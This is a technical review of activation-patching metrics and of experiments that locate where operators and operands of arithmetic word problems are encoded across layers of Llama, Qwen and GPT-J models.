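The scores peak at different layers. The logit difference between "18" and "4" is largest at layer 4, where the model answers 8, because "4" is still falling faster than "18" and the measure ignores "8". The normalized effect has the same problem, and it also equals 1 at the top layer by construction, although the source run never favoured 18. This makes the source run the wrong reference for a composed answer. A better one is the probability the model normally gives a correct answer, which Variengien and Winsor divided by, or an ordinary run on "11 + 7 =". *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models pick the larger of several numbers, keeps the source run in the denominator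 but warns that the result then works only as a common scale, and that a full effect need not equal 1.

### How each score can mislead

Log-probability flattens out as it approaches 0. If an answer's logit is 5 above all the other tokens combined, its log-probability is −0.007; if it is 10 above, −0.00005. These two points look the same on a plot, even though the model is far more confident in the second case. In an experiment by Heimersheim and Nanda, GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The log-probability of the right answer levels off after layer 17, while the logit difference keeps growing.

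When log-probabilities are very low, large changes may matter little. A rise from −12 to −6 multiplies a probability by about 400, from 0.0006% to 0.25%, but the model's answer stays the same. Small rises in this range can also occur without a transfer. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so if a patch disrupted the computation and the model assigned them all equal probability, each would have a log-probability of −10.8, and an answer that started at −12 would rise.

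Log-probability can also rise for every number at once. Suppose the model has only a 10% chance of starting its answer with a number after a story, but is nearly certain to do so after an equation. Copying the equation's state into the story then raises every number's log-probability by about 2.3 (the logarithm of 10), whatever the operator. A patch that only suppresses the original answer also raises every other token. In the invented table, "4" starts with 90% of the probability, so removing it entirely would raise the others by about 2.4. The composed answer gained 6.6 at layer 3, which suppression alone can't explain. A simple safeguard is to check whether a few numbers that no combination of the two prompts would give, such as 23, also rise.

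The logit difference doesn't change when something raises both answers equally, and it doesn't flatten out. However, it can make a patch that disrupts everything look partly successful. The unpatched model is confident in the original answer, so such a patch lowers that answer the most and narrows the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts* does this by reporting the logit difference next to the log-probabilities of both answers. One can also subtract the gap measured after a control patch, a method known as difference-in-differences.

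Equal changes in the model's state produce very unequal changes in plain probability. Adding 2 to a logit turns a probability of 0.2% into 1.5%, but a probability of 15% into 57%. This makes gradual changes look sudden and hides effects when the probability is near zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that work against the right answer in sentences such as "John gave a book to". After they altered the prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 points. One of the two heads known to work against the answer went undetected. In a version where the starting probability was 0.05%, both went undetected, while the logit difference still revealed them. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability as a score.

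*Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses probability, adding the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1, on the grounds that raw logits can mislead when two prompts leave very different amounts of probability for the answers under study. This concern is fair, because the logit difference can be 3 whether the two answers hold most of the probability or almost none. But probability would have shown almost nothing in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments. In 59% of its examples, "acceptable" had a probability below 0.1, and the shifts were visible only on a logarithmic scale. Composed answers usually start with even lower probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that scores take almost no computation once the model has run, so a study can use several. Where the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

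### Small denominators

An early arithmetic result shows what can go wrong with a ratio. Stolfo and colleagues had measured the effect of patching with a formula of their own. With $r$ for the source answer, $r'$ for the original answer, $P_*$ for probabilities in the receiving run and $P_{pt}$ for those after the patch, it reads

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{pt}(r)-P_*(r)}{P_*(r)} + \frac{P_*(r')-P_{pt}(r')}{P_{pt}(r')}\right]$$

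Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it two solved examples and then a question such as "$X + Y$ =", and patched the output of one MLP block at a time at the last position. The receiving prompt had the same operator but different random numbers. Using Stolfo and colleagues' formula, they found an extremely sharp peak, as in the original work, and traced its sharpness to the first term. The model gives almost no probability to the answer to a different arithmetic problem, so $P_*(r)$ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies every difference between layers.

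Suppose a patch raises the source answer from 0.001% to 0.1%. The first fraction is 99. If another patch raises it from 1% to 50%, the fraction is only 49, even though only the second patch brings the answer close to being chosen. For any single pair of prompts, $P_*(r)$ is the same at every layer, so the first fraction stretches the curve without moving its peak. This problem therefore affects the height of the peak that Stolfo and colleagues reported more than its location. In an average over many pairs, however, the pairs with the smallest denominators have the most weight and could also shift the peak.

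The normalized effect has the same weakness when the source and receiving runs have similar scores. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) found that near-zero denominators turned tiny changes into enormous percentages. For its main results, it instead counts how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. Other researchers keep the ratio and add safeguards. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets the score to zero when the denominator is smaller than one millionth and limits values to between 0 and 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) checks the denominator against the same threshold but does not restrict the range of values.

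A lower limit of one millionth on the denominator prevents division by zero, but a denominator of 0.01 still multiplies every change by 100. Cutting off the negative scores also creates a positive average for a patch that has no effect, because its scores should scatter around 0.

Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly prevents the denominator from having the wrong sign when $M$ is the logit difference between the source answer and the original answer. A correct source run makes $M$ positive, and a correct receiving run makes it negative. The denominator can still be small if $M$ is close to zero in both runs. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the average denominator was between 10 and 13 logits, well above zero.

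### Counting changed answers

The flip share measures whether the model gives a different answer, which is what most readers would care about. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) counts every run in which the most likely token changes. That is too loose for operators, because 18, 8 and a meaningless token would all count as changes from 4. Counting only composed answers is stricter, but it ignores effects that fall short of the threshold, so layer 2 scores zero in the invented table. Similarly, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, almost no answers changed at some positions even though the normalized effect still moved.

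Some researchers simplify the count by comparing only the answers they are tracking. This is risky because a patch can ruin the model's predictions. If it leaves "18" with a probability of 0.0002 and "4" with 0.0001, "18" wins the comparison even though the model would output neither.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against this by setting a minimum probability. They gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together still had a probability of at least 0.30. With this minimum, a random vector of the same length as the real state flipped about 2% of answers, and a state copied from an unrelated prompt with the same answer flipped about 4%.

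Their design has a composed answer of its own. The receiving prompt always used the standard rule and a number above 5, so its answer was "dog". They copied the last position's state into it from three kinds of prompt:

| Source prompt | Source answer | Result if the state carries "true" or "false" | Result if the state carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat | cat |
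| Swapped rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

The bottom row is the most informative. Both prompts call for "dog", so "cat" can only come from combining the source prompt's "false" with the receiving prompt's rule. In Gemma-3-4B, with the rule in English, patches from these prompts at layers 20 to 22 produced "cat" at least 97% of the time, while patches from prompts with the swapped rule and a number above 5 never did. At layer 23 the results reversed, with the first kind of patch producing "cat" 0% of the time and the second kind 99%. Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test with three models and six languages. They had set a standard in advance of at least 60% flips for the bottom row of the table and at most 20% for the middle row at the chosen layer, and 17 of the 18 combinations met it.

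The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% because of how the curve was read. Thavarasa and Sukumar chose the layer at which patches from the top row's prompts flipped the most answers. In Qwen3-8B that curve stays at 95% or above from layer 23 onwards, so one or two prompts decided which layer was highest. The Tamil results pass at layer 23. When a curve has a plateau, its highest point means very little, so it is better to report the whole range.

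It is less certain that the copied state contains the verdict "false". It might contain the number itself, say 3, for which the receiving prompt's rule would also give "cat". As evidence against this, Thavarasa and Sukumar report that patching the number's position had its largest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. But that only shows that later layers no longer read the number from its own position, and the last position could have kept a copy. Their stronger evidence is that replacing only the part of the state along a learned "true or false" direction moved the logit difference 67% of the way, compared with 3% for a random direction. They note that copying states between rules with different thresholds would settle the matter, but they did not run that test.

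A minimum probability of 0.30 would not suit every experiment. In the symbolic example above, it would have excluded a successful transfer, because "2" and "8" together had a probability below 6% and "x" had nearly all the rest. With a symbolic source, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two numbers is therefore still the better guide.

### What averages hide

Published curves usually show an average over many pairs of prompts, which may not resemble the curve for any single pair. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that took requests calling for an external tool, such as a question about the weather, and replaced the state at the last position with one from small talk. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect over five requests grew steadily from 3.4 logits at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, with no peak in the middle layers,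 but two of the five requests had their largest effect at layers 15 and 16.

A minority of high values can also pull the average well above the typical value. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) transfers states between differently worded versions of a task. Its mean recovery for Llama-3.1 over all cases and layers was 0.275, but the median was 0.067. Some tasks, such as spelling a word backwards, showed no recovery at any layer in five of the six models.

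Very unlikely answers weigh heavily in an average of log-probabilities. Suppose the patch works on one pair of prompts, where "18" ends at −0.1, and fails completely on another, where "18" ends at −11.9. The average is −6.0. The average is also −6.0 if "18" ends at −6.0 in both pairs, although the patch then changes neither answer. Average probability distinguishes the two cases (45% against 0.25%), and so does the flip share (one in two against none).

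A crossing in the averaged curves doesn't mean that most pairs cross at that layer. If half of the pairs switch to the composed answer at layer 13 and half at layer 15, the average will show one gradual rise, whose steepness depends on how much the pairs differ as well as on how the model works. Confidence intervals show how precisely the average is known, provided that they account for similarity between prompts. Qu and Gomes computed theirs by resampling whole story templates, because versions of the same story are not independent tests. Even when the interval is narrow, individual pairs may vary widely, and only their separate curves can show how much.

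## What did the first experiments on word problems find?

Cheng and colleagues first tested how much chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before it answers, helps with word problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems, it raised the accuracy of four Llama and Qwen models by an average of 58.7 percentage points when the task was to evaluate a finished expression, but by only 6.7 points when the task was to turn a story with letters in place of numbers into an expression such as x − y. The models could often produce the right expression without writing out any steps. Patching can show whether they also work out what to calculate during the single pass that produces a numerical answer, which accuracy scores can't show.

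Cheng and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, with the same abstract as their preprint. Their abstract-then-compute hypothesis is that the last position receives the operator first and then the operands, after which MLP blocks do the calculation. Qu and Gomes later refined this account into four stages.

### The stories

The 3,600 problems come from 1,200 templates. Half the templates have one operator. The other half cover the four ways of joining three numbers with plus and minus signs, as when someone has x stamps, gets y more and loses z. The multiplication and division stories are built differently from the rest. For example, one template gives the power each server rack uses and asks for the total, while its partner gives the total and asks for the average per rack.

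Cheng and colleagues ran these problems through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and patched only the last position.

### Finding candidate layers

Before any cross-prompt patching, they looked for the relevant layers with the logit lens, which they call logit attribution. For a token $t$ and a vector $h$ from inside the model, the score is

$$\mathrm{logit}(t) = \big\langle W_U[t],\ \mathrm{LN}(h) \big\rangle$$

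where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix, and $W_U[t]$ is that matrix's vector for $t$. They computed it at four points in every layer: for the attention output alone, for the MLP output alone, and for the residual stream after each block had added its update. High scores for "+", "add" or "addition" counted as signs of the operator. High scores for the numbers in the story, or for the answer, counted as signs of operands and computation.

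In Llama, the attention outputs began to favour operator words at around layers 13 and 14. Earlier layers already seemed to carry features common to all operators, so the score for "+" alone would have been a poor guide. The gap between the scores for "+" and "−" began to differ between addition and subtraction stories at layers 13 and 14. The attention outputs favoured the operands at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP outputs favoured the answer from layer 18.

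Two sets of patching experiments then tested whether the model used the information the lens had detected. When the prompts had the same numbers but different operators (5 + 3 into 5 − 3), the effect of patching attention outputs and whole layers rose from around layer 13. When they had the same operator but different numbers (5 + 3 into 11 + 7), that effect rose at layers 15 and 16, and the effect of patching MLP outputs peaked at layer 18. The two designs were meant to differ only in whether the operator or the numbers changed, so the delay of about two layers is good evidence that Llama brings in the operator before the numbers.

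Studies of bare arithmetic found similar timing for the operands. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced problems such as "226 − 68 =" through the same model and found one attention head in layer 15 that copies the second operand to the last position and one in layer 16 that copies the first. In *All for One*, blocking the last token from reading the other tokens at layer 15 sharply lowered accuracy on every arithmetic task, and blocking it at layer 16 did so on all but two. Yan found that Llama could add without any attention from layer 18 onwards but failed when attention was removed from layer 17 onwards. Yan numbers layers from 1 and *All for One* numbers them from 0, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in *All for One*.

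The calculation is less precisely located than "layer 18" suggests. Nikankin and colleagues could train a probe to read the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards, but in *All for One* the answer did not reliably appear among the logit lens's top three tokens until about layer 24. Swapping a single MLP output affects word problems most at layer 18, though the MLP blocks on either side probably contribute to the calculation too.

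### Sources with numbers

Cheng and colleagues used these layers to predict the results of a patching sweep from 5 + 3 into 11 − 7. They expected the composed answer, 18, to become more likely at layers 13 and 14, and the source answer, 8, to become more likely from layer 15 and nearly certain at layer 18.

The composed answer did start to rise at layer 13, peak at layer 14 and fall at layer 15. The original answer, 4, fell after layer 13, and the source answer settled by layer 18. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern for the other operator combinations they plotted.

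The fall at layer 15 matters as much as the rise. General damage from the patch might raise 18 a little, but that effect should not appear at layer 14 and disappear at layer 15, where a separate experiment had shown the operands arriving. One part of the prediction failed, because the source answer began to rise at layer 13, two layers before its operands were expected.

### Sources with letters

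The source story called for x − y and the receiving story called for 5 + 3. In Llama, the log-probability of the composed answer, 5 − 3 = 2, rose from layer 13, peaked at layer 15, and then declined. At its peak, it overtook the log-probability of the original answer, 8.

This is the strongest result in the paper, because the source contains no numerical answer that the patch could copy. It also shows that the last position in the source run carries information about the operator before the model needs it. The first token of the answer is "x" whether a symbolic story calls for x + y or x − y, so the model can predict the next token without knowing the operator. Cheng and colleagues conclude that middle layers prepare for tokens beyond the next one.

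They describe the crossing at layer 15 as a flip in the model's prediction, but their curves can't establish that. The copied state also favours "x", which the plots leave out, so "2" could have overtaken "8" while the model still answered "x". They don't report how often "2" became the first choice, which would have settled this. The curves do show that the patch changed which of the two numbers the model ranked higher.

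The composed answer peaked one layer later than with numerical sources, probably because there are no source operands to displace 5 and 3 at layer 15. But a patch after layer 15 also erases whatever layer 15 had just copied from the receiving prompt. If Llama handled stories as it handles bare arithmetic, the patch would erase the second operand, 3, and the composed answer should already be weaker. Later layers may be able to copy the operand again, or operands may travel differently in stories. *All for One* provides some evidence that stories need other routes. It tested a cut-down Llama in which information specific to a problem could reach the last token only in layers 15 and 16. This model solved 85% of the bare additions that the full model gets right, but only 0.5% of the additions told as a story about cookies.

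### How far the result holds across formats

Cheng and colleagues claim that the state at layers 13 and 14 doesn't depend on the problem's surface form or template. They base this on two comparisons. First, sources with letters work as well as sources with numbers, although the model is about to write an expression in one case and a number in the other. Second, the curves were nearly identical whether the source and receiving templates differed minimally, such as getting more apples and giving apples away, or were paired at random, so that a story about glaciers might supply the state for a story about stuffed animals.

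The second comparison rules out a good deal. If the patch worked by replacing "gives away" with "gets" in an otherwise identical sentence, it should have worked less well between unrelated stories of different lengths. Symbolic multiplication and division also transferred into addition stories. Nothing in a story about someone who has 5 apples and gets 3 more suggests multiplying them, so the instruction to multiply has to come from the patch. (Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose receiving numbers that divide evenly.)

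Still, both prompts were always short English stories from the same collection. The experiments did not copy a state into a story from the bare expression "x − y" or from a story in another language, so "surface form" here covers only the plot and whether quantities are written as letters or numbers. Random pairing also doesn't remove cues shared by most stories with the same operator. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, losing things or giving them away goes with subtraction, and a question about an average goes with division. A copied state that represented "some of these are gone" would make later layers subtract, just as one that represented "subtract" would. A story whose verb suggests the wrong operator, like the one about Mia, who buys 3 apples and then has 5, could distinguish these two states.

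### Qwen and two-operator problems

The two Qwen models showed the same order of events at different layers:

| Model | Layers in the model | Operator at the last position | Computation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13–14 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 18–20 | about 22–23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 29–32 | 36 |

The operator appears about 40% of the way through Llama and 60% or more through both Qwen models, so neither a layer number nor a fraction of the depth carries over between the two families. With numerical sources, the log-probability of the composed answer started to rise at the beginning of the operator stage and peaked by its end. The source answer's log-probability rose throughout that stage and reached about 0 as computation began. With symbolic sources, the composed answer's log-probability also peaked at the operator stage, and the original answer's fell sharply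 from the same point. Cheng and colleagues plotted symbolic sources going into all four kinds of receiving problem for Llama and Qwen 7B, but for Qwen 14B they omitted those that require multiplication.

The Qwen curves are weaker evidence than the Llama curves because Cheng and colleagues don't mention scoring more than the first token, which in Qwen is only one digit.

Problems with two operators could test whether the copied state specifies which operator goes with which number. Single-operator problems can't test this because every subtraction template in the dataset calls for the first number minus the second, so a state that means "subtract" and one that means "subtract the second number from the first" lead to the same composed answer. With two operators, the expressions x + y − z and x − y + z both contain one plus and one minus, but for 9, 4 and 2 they give 11 and 7. The copied state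 has to distinguish between them to produce the right composed answer.

Cheng and colleagues ran this experiment only on the Qwen models, because Llama solved too few of the problems (16.5%). They published logit-lens curves for all four expressions and cross-prompt curves with symbolic sources, but they don't identify layers for either operator or discuss whether the model keeps the two in the right order. The two-operator results therefore add little to their argument, although two-operator problems are the hardest test of the idea that the model forms a whole expression rather than just selecting an operation.

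### Why does the source answer rise so early?

On a strict reading of abstract-then-compute, a patch at layer 13 contains the plus operator but no numbers, so it should not raise the answer to 5 + 3 more than the answer to any other sum. Cheng and colleagues attribute the source answer's first rise, at layer 13, to the operator and its second, at layer 15, to the operands. They don't explain how the operator could raise the answer without the numbers, and there are at least four possible explanations.

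The simplest explanation for the early rise in "8" is that the patch lowers the probability of the original answer, "4", and so raises the probability of other tokens. "18" gains much of the probability that "4" loses, which leaves less for "8", but some early rise would be unsurprising.

A second explanation is that the new operator makes a whole range of answers more likely. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama does arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a crude rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. Suppose the receiving prompt is 40 − 12 = 28 and the source is 30 + 25 = 55. Patching in the plus turns the problem into 40 + 12 = 52, and a neuron that raises the scores of numbers between 50 and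 60 would make both 52 and 55 more likely. With numbers up to 50, sums are usually larger than differences, so the source's sum will tend to be closer to the composed answer than to the original.

Some information about the operands may also arrive before layer 15. To reproduce Llama's subtraction, Nikankin and colleagues needed two heads in layer 13 and one in layer 14, among others, but they do not say what these heads carry. *All for One* reports that attention in layer 13 matters for problems of the form A − B + C and A − B − C, but does not establish why. These heads may carry information about the numbers, but they may just as well carry information about the minus sign.

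Finally, the source answer and the composed answer are sometimes the same number by coincidence. If the operands are random whole numbers from 1 to 50, two sums match about 1.3% of the time, which is too rare to matter much in Llama. But if only the first digit counts in Qwen, the source answer's curve will rise with the composed answer's in about 13% of pairs, because that is how often two such sums share a first digit.

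The earlier patches with the same operator and different numbers help to choose between these explanations. If the operands of 5 + 3 had started to reach the last position at layer 13, copying that state into 11 + 7 should have favoured 8 from layer 13 as well. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect rose only at layers 15 and 16. The first two explanations predict this, because copying a plus into an addition problem gives the model no reason to drop the original answer or shift to a new range of answers. Both are therefore more likely than an early arrival of the operands. The evidence isn't conclusive, because that experiment used the normalized effect. If the source and receiving runs differ by 20 logits, a gain of 1 logit for the source answer appears as 0.05, which is easy to miss on a plot.

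A better test would track the answer to a third sum that appears in neither prompt, such as 15 for 9 + 6. If 15 rises at layer 13 as much as 8 does, the early rise has nothing to do with the source's operands. If 8 rises more, and this holds over many pairs with answers of similar size, some operand information must already be present at that layer. Cheng and colleagues tracked only three answers, and they don't give the size of the early rise in numbers. The rise may not have affected the model's answer, since in Yan's bare additions, patches that early never made Llama give the source's sum.

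### Limits and missing controls

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English problems, divided problem-solving into only two skills, and studied only answers that the model gives in a single step. They left a detailed analysis of the components involved to later work. They also say that computing resources restricted them to models of up to 12 billion parameters, although one of the models they patched has 14 billion.

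Two controls are missing from that list and from their descriptions of the experiments. The first is a patch between problems with the same operator. They define the symbolic source only as a problem with a different operator from the receiving one. Copying a state from a symbolic x + y problem into 5 + 3 would show how much a state from a story with letters lowers the model's score for "8" when the operator stays the same. The second is a patch with a random vector, which would show how much of the effect any large disturbance could cause.

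The range of operators they tried partly makes up for this. A general preference for small numbers might explain why "2" overtakes "8" after a patch from x − y, but not why "15" overtakes "8" after a patch from x × y. Suppression is harder to rule out. If the letter format simply pushed "8" down, both "2" and "15" could overtake it whichever operator the source used. Plotting "15" after the subtraction patch and "2" after the multiplication patch would have tested this without extra runs of the model.

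## Do other studies find the operator at the same depth?

In Cheng and colleagues' word problems, the operator reached the last position of Llama-3 8B at layers 13 and 14, and the operands followed at layers 15 and 16. Other researchers have traced arithmetic through the same model and several others, and they mostly agree about the operands. Their findings on the operator are harder to compare, because several of these studies never varied it and the rest used very different prompts.

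### Symbols and short questions

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They asked each question in six forms, from "11 + 7 =" to "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", each preceded by two solved examples. In the main experiment, the source and receiving prompts had the same operator but different numbers. The researchers copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time, at one position.

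Large effects came from the first MLP block at the operands' own tokens, from the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and from the MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last position. To separate blocks that carry the operands from blocks that carry the result, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a result of 32 over a result of 32 changes nothing, so a block that carries only the result should lose its effect. The last-position MLP blocks in the upper half of the model lost nearly all of their effect, and their share of the combined effect of all MLP blocks fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The attention curve kept its shape and still peaked at layer 13. Attention therefore seems to bring in the operands, and the MLP blocks at layers 19 and 20 seem to write the answer. Three other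 models showed the same drop in the effect of the last-position MLP blocks.

They then kept the numbers and changed the operator, for example from "the sum of 11 and 7" to "the product of 11 and 7". The same attention and MLP blocks at the last position had large effects, as did early MLP blocks at the operator's own token. So operator information seems to pass through the same components as operand information. But the experiment doesn't identify a separate layer for the operator, and can't show whether operator information reaches the last position before operand information does. It also lacks the equal-answer control, because changing the operator while keeping the numbers nearly always changes the answer. Some of the late MLP effect (31.4% of the total this time) must therefore come from the change in the answer and not from the operator.

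Zhang and Nanda showed that the formula behind these figures exaggerates peaks. But Stolfo and colleagues had also checked their main experiment using differences in log-probability, and the same blocks stood out.

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual attention heads in Llama-3 8B. Their prompts were four-token expressions, such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples. For each prompt, they took activations from a random second prompt with a different answer, so the numbers usually changed and the operator often did too. Very few heads had much effect. To check their selection, they replaced the output of everything outside the selected circuit with its average over many prompts. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, while multiplication needed 20.

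Three heads belong to the circuit for every operator. Two are the operand-copying heads in layers 15 and 16, and the third is an operator-copying head in layer 2.

That is 11 layers earlier than in the stories. Nikankin and colleagues also blocked the earlier attention that could have carried information from other tokens to the operator's position, and the circuit worked just as well. So the head copies information that comes from the "−" token alone. This makes sense because a bare expression contains the operator, so a head can copy it at once, whereas in a story the model first has to infer it.

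Llama may not have all the operator information it needs by layer 2. The subtraction circuit also contains the heads in layers 13 and 14 whose role nobody has established, and the one in layer 14 is part of the addition and multiplication circuits too. These are the layers where Cheng and colleagues found the operator in stories, so the model may also add or refine operator information there in symbolic problems.

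Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, studied expressions with two operators, such as "3 + 4 * 5", in Llama 3.2 3B. They trained a probe on the states at the operators' own tokens to tell whether each operator applies first or second. After the first layer's attention block, the probe was 100% accurate. They also swapped selected entries between the vectors for "+" and "*". In some prompts, this changed the answer to the one you get by ignoring the usual order of operations, which for "3 + 4 * 5" would be 35 instead of 23.

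The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the probe may be reading brackets or positions. In "2 * 3 + 4" and "2 * (3 + 4)", the text up to the star is the same, but the star applies first in one expression and second in the other. In a decoder-only model, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at the star must be the same in both expressions unless the tokenizer merges the star with the bracket. The probe can therefore get every case right only if the test set leaves out such pairs or the tokens themselves reveal the answer. The study also doesn't report when operator information reaches the last position, so it can't confirm or contradict either layer 2 or layer 13.

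### When information stops moving

Some experiments only put an upper limit on the layer by which operator information reaches the last position. On Yan's addition problems, Llama-3 8B no longer needed attention from layer 18 onwards, so any operator information that the later layers use must have arrived by then.

This limit is less strict than it seems, because every prompt in the experiment had the form "Calculate: a+b =". A model that adds by default could pass the test without any information about the operator. The boundary may also be at a later layer for other operations. In Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, five of the 20 multiplication heads and one of the six division heads are in layers after Yan's boundary. If those heads bring in information from earlier positions, that transfer continues in later layers for multiplication and division than for addition.

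*All for One* tested how little information the same model needs to move between positions. For the first 15 layers, the experiment replaced the state at each position with an average over prompts that had the same token at that position and the same operators, but random numbers everywhere else. The average kept what those prompts had in common, including the operator, and removed the particular numbers at other positions. In the next two layers, 15 and 16, the last token could read from the other positions. After that, it could read only itself and the marker that opens the text.

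On sums of three numbers, this cut-down model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves. So no information about the particular combination of numbers needs to reach the last position before layer 15 or after layer 16. The averages contained the operator, so this result doesn't show when the operator reaches the last position. The attention patterns suggest that it may have arrived before layer 15. Of the heads that mattered in those two layers, some attended mostly to the opening marker and the rest attended to the operands. If the operator were still being moved to the last position in those layers, at least one of these heads should have attended to it, but none did.

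The window was earlier and wider in older models. GPT-J needed eight layers, 9 to 16, and Pythia 6.9B needed seven, 9 to 15. Even then, the cut-down models solved fewer than two thirds of the additions that the full models got right. For GPT-J, the window overlaps heavily with the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 that Stolfo and colleagues found by patching, and because the two methods are so different, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

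The cut-down Llama almost completely failed on stories. It could handle sums written in words, keeping all of the full model's correct answers on "The sum of A and B is" and 99.5% of them on "If you add A to B, you will get", but it also failed on a line of Python code that adds two variables. A likely explanation is that information about a number in a story passes through other tokens first. In "Jane has 4 cookies", it may move from the 4 to "cookies" or to the end of the sentence, and the averaging over the first 15 layers would erase it there. The operator should have survived, provided that the averages kept the wording of the story fixed as they kept the operators fixed in the expressions. So although Cheng and colleagues found the operands arriving at layers 15 and 16 in stories too, they may have come by a different route than in the expressions.

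*Arithmetic in the Wild* used calendar questions in Llama-3.1 8B. Questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" always call for addition, so the offset, "two", is an operand. When the experimenters copied the whole last-position state at layer 15 from this question into "What day is five days after Thursday?", the answer became Saturday, two days after Thursday. Over many such pairs, the patch produced the expected combination of the copied offset and the original starting day 81% of the time. Patching the whole state could never transfer the starting day alone, because the day reached the last position after the offset. From about layer 18, the copied state contained the finished result.

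The researchers trained a method to look for a small set of directions, at most 16 among thousands, that carries one operand and not the other. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping only those directions changed the day, month or hour without changing the offset, or the reverse, more than 90% of the time. Just after the block, they could no longer cleanly swap either operand, but they could swap the result. In ordinary additions, the same method separated the two numbers only 62 to 64% of the time. Switching off 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP block cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Patching MLP outputs also had its largest effect on Cheng and colleagues' word problems at layer 18.

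"Saturday" mixes parts of two prompts, so it is a composed answer in the broad sense, but no operator changed. Any ingredient that reaches the last position before the others will produce such a window. A composed answer is evidence about an operator only if the two prompts call for different operators and the answer requires the source prompt's operator. The answer 18 meets this condition when the prompts are 5 + 3 and 11 − 7, but no answer in the calendar questions or Yan's additions does.

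### Multi-step word problems

Only Qu and Gomes in this group follow operations and operands separately through stories, as Cheng and colleagues did, but their stories are much harder. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to form something like (x − y − z) × u before it can put in the numbers. Templates produce many versions of each story with different names and numbers. The main model was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, which has 80 layers.

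In their account, the model drops the details of the story by layer 22, selects the operations by layer 36, attaches the numbers at layer 40, and does the calculation in the remaining layers.

They first found these boundaries without any patching. For 1,200 problems that the model solved without writing out steps, they saved the vector at the position just before the answer and measured how similar the vectors' directions were. Vectors from different templates moved apart at layer 22 and again at layer 36. Vectors from the same template stayed equally similar until layer 40, then began to differ. So information about the kind of problem reaches this position before information about its specific numbers, such as whether there are 16 eggs or 20.

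Probes at the same position indicated what had changed. A probe for names and objects from the story dropped from 78% accuracy to near chance at layer 22, and a probe for the operand numbers jumped from chance to 77% at layer 40. Probes could already read the operators by layer 22. On SVAMP, a second collection of word problems, the operator probe scored 90% at that layer and 98% from layer 36 on. The model seems to have information about which operators a problem involves well before the boundary where Qu and Gomes say it has a plan.

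No probe could show what happens at layer 36 itself, because a plan can be written as many equivalent formulas, so there is no single correct label to train on. The evidence for this stage comes from patching.

Each pair in that experiment consists of a padded problem and a version of it with an extra clause that requires one more step. The padding itself lowered accuracy only slightly, from 95.0% to 93.4% with written steps.

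When Qu and Gomes copied the shorter question's states over the longer one's and let the model write out its solution, the effect on the final answer faded between layers 22 and 36. The model generates each word of the solution in a new pass, in which the layers up to the patch read the original question and the layers above it read the copy. The fading therefore shows that the model reads the operations mostly below layer 36, but not that it reads them once and then stores them.

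In the other test, Qu and Gomes put the same worked solution after both problems. It is complete for the shorter problem but lacks the last step of the longer one. The model should next write the marker that introduces the final answer if it is solving the shorter problem, and continue working if it is solving the longer one. The sharp rise between layers 30 and 36 was in this marker's log-probability when they patched the solution's final token.

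Their "operation plan" is broader than one operator. The pairs differ in whether a step exists at all, not in whether it uses a plus or a minus, and the scores don't track a composed answer. A copied state that encoded only "the solution is complete" would make the model write the marker just as readily as one that encoded every operation in order. The result is consistent with the model having a plan by layer 36, but it doesn't show what the plan contains.

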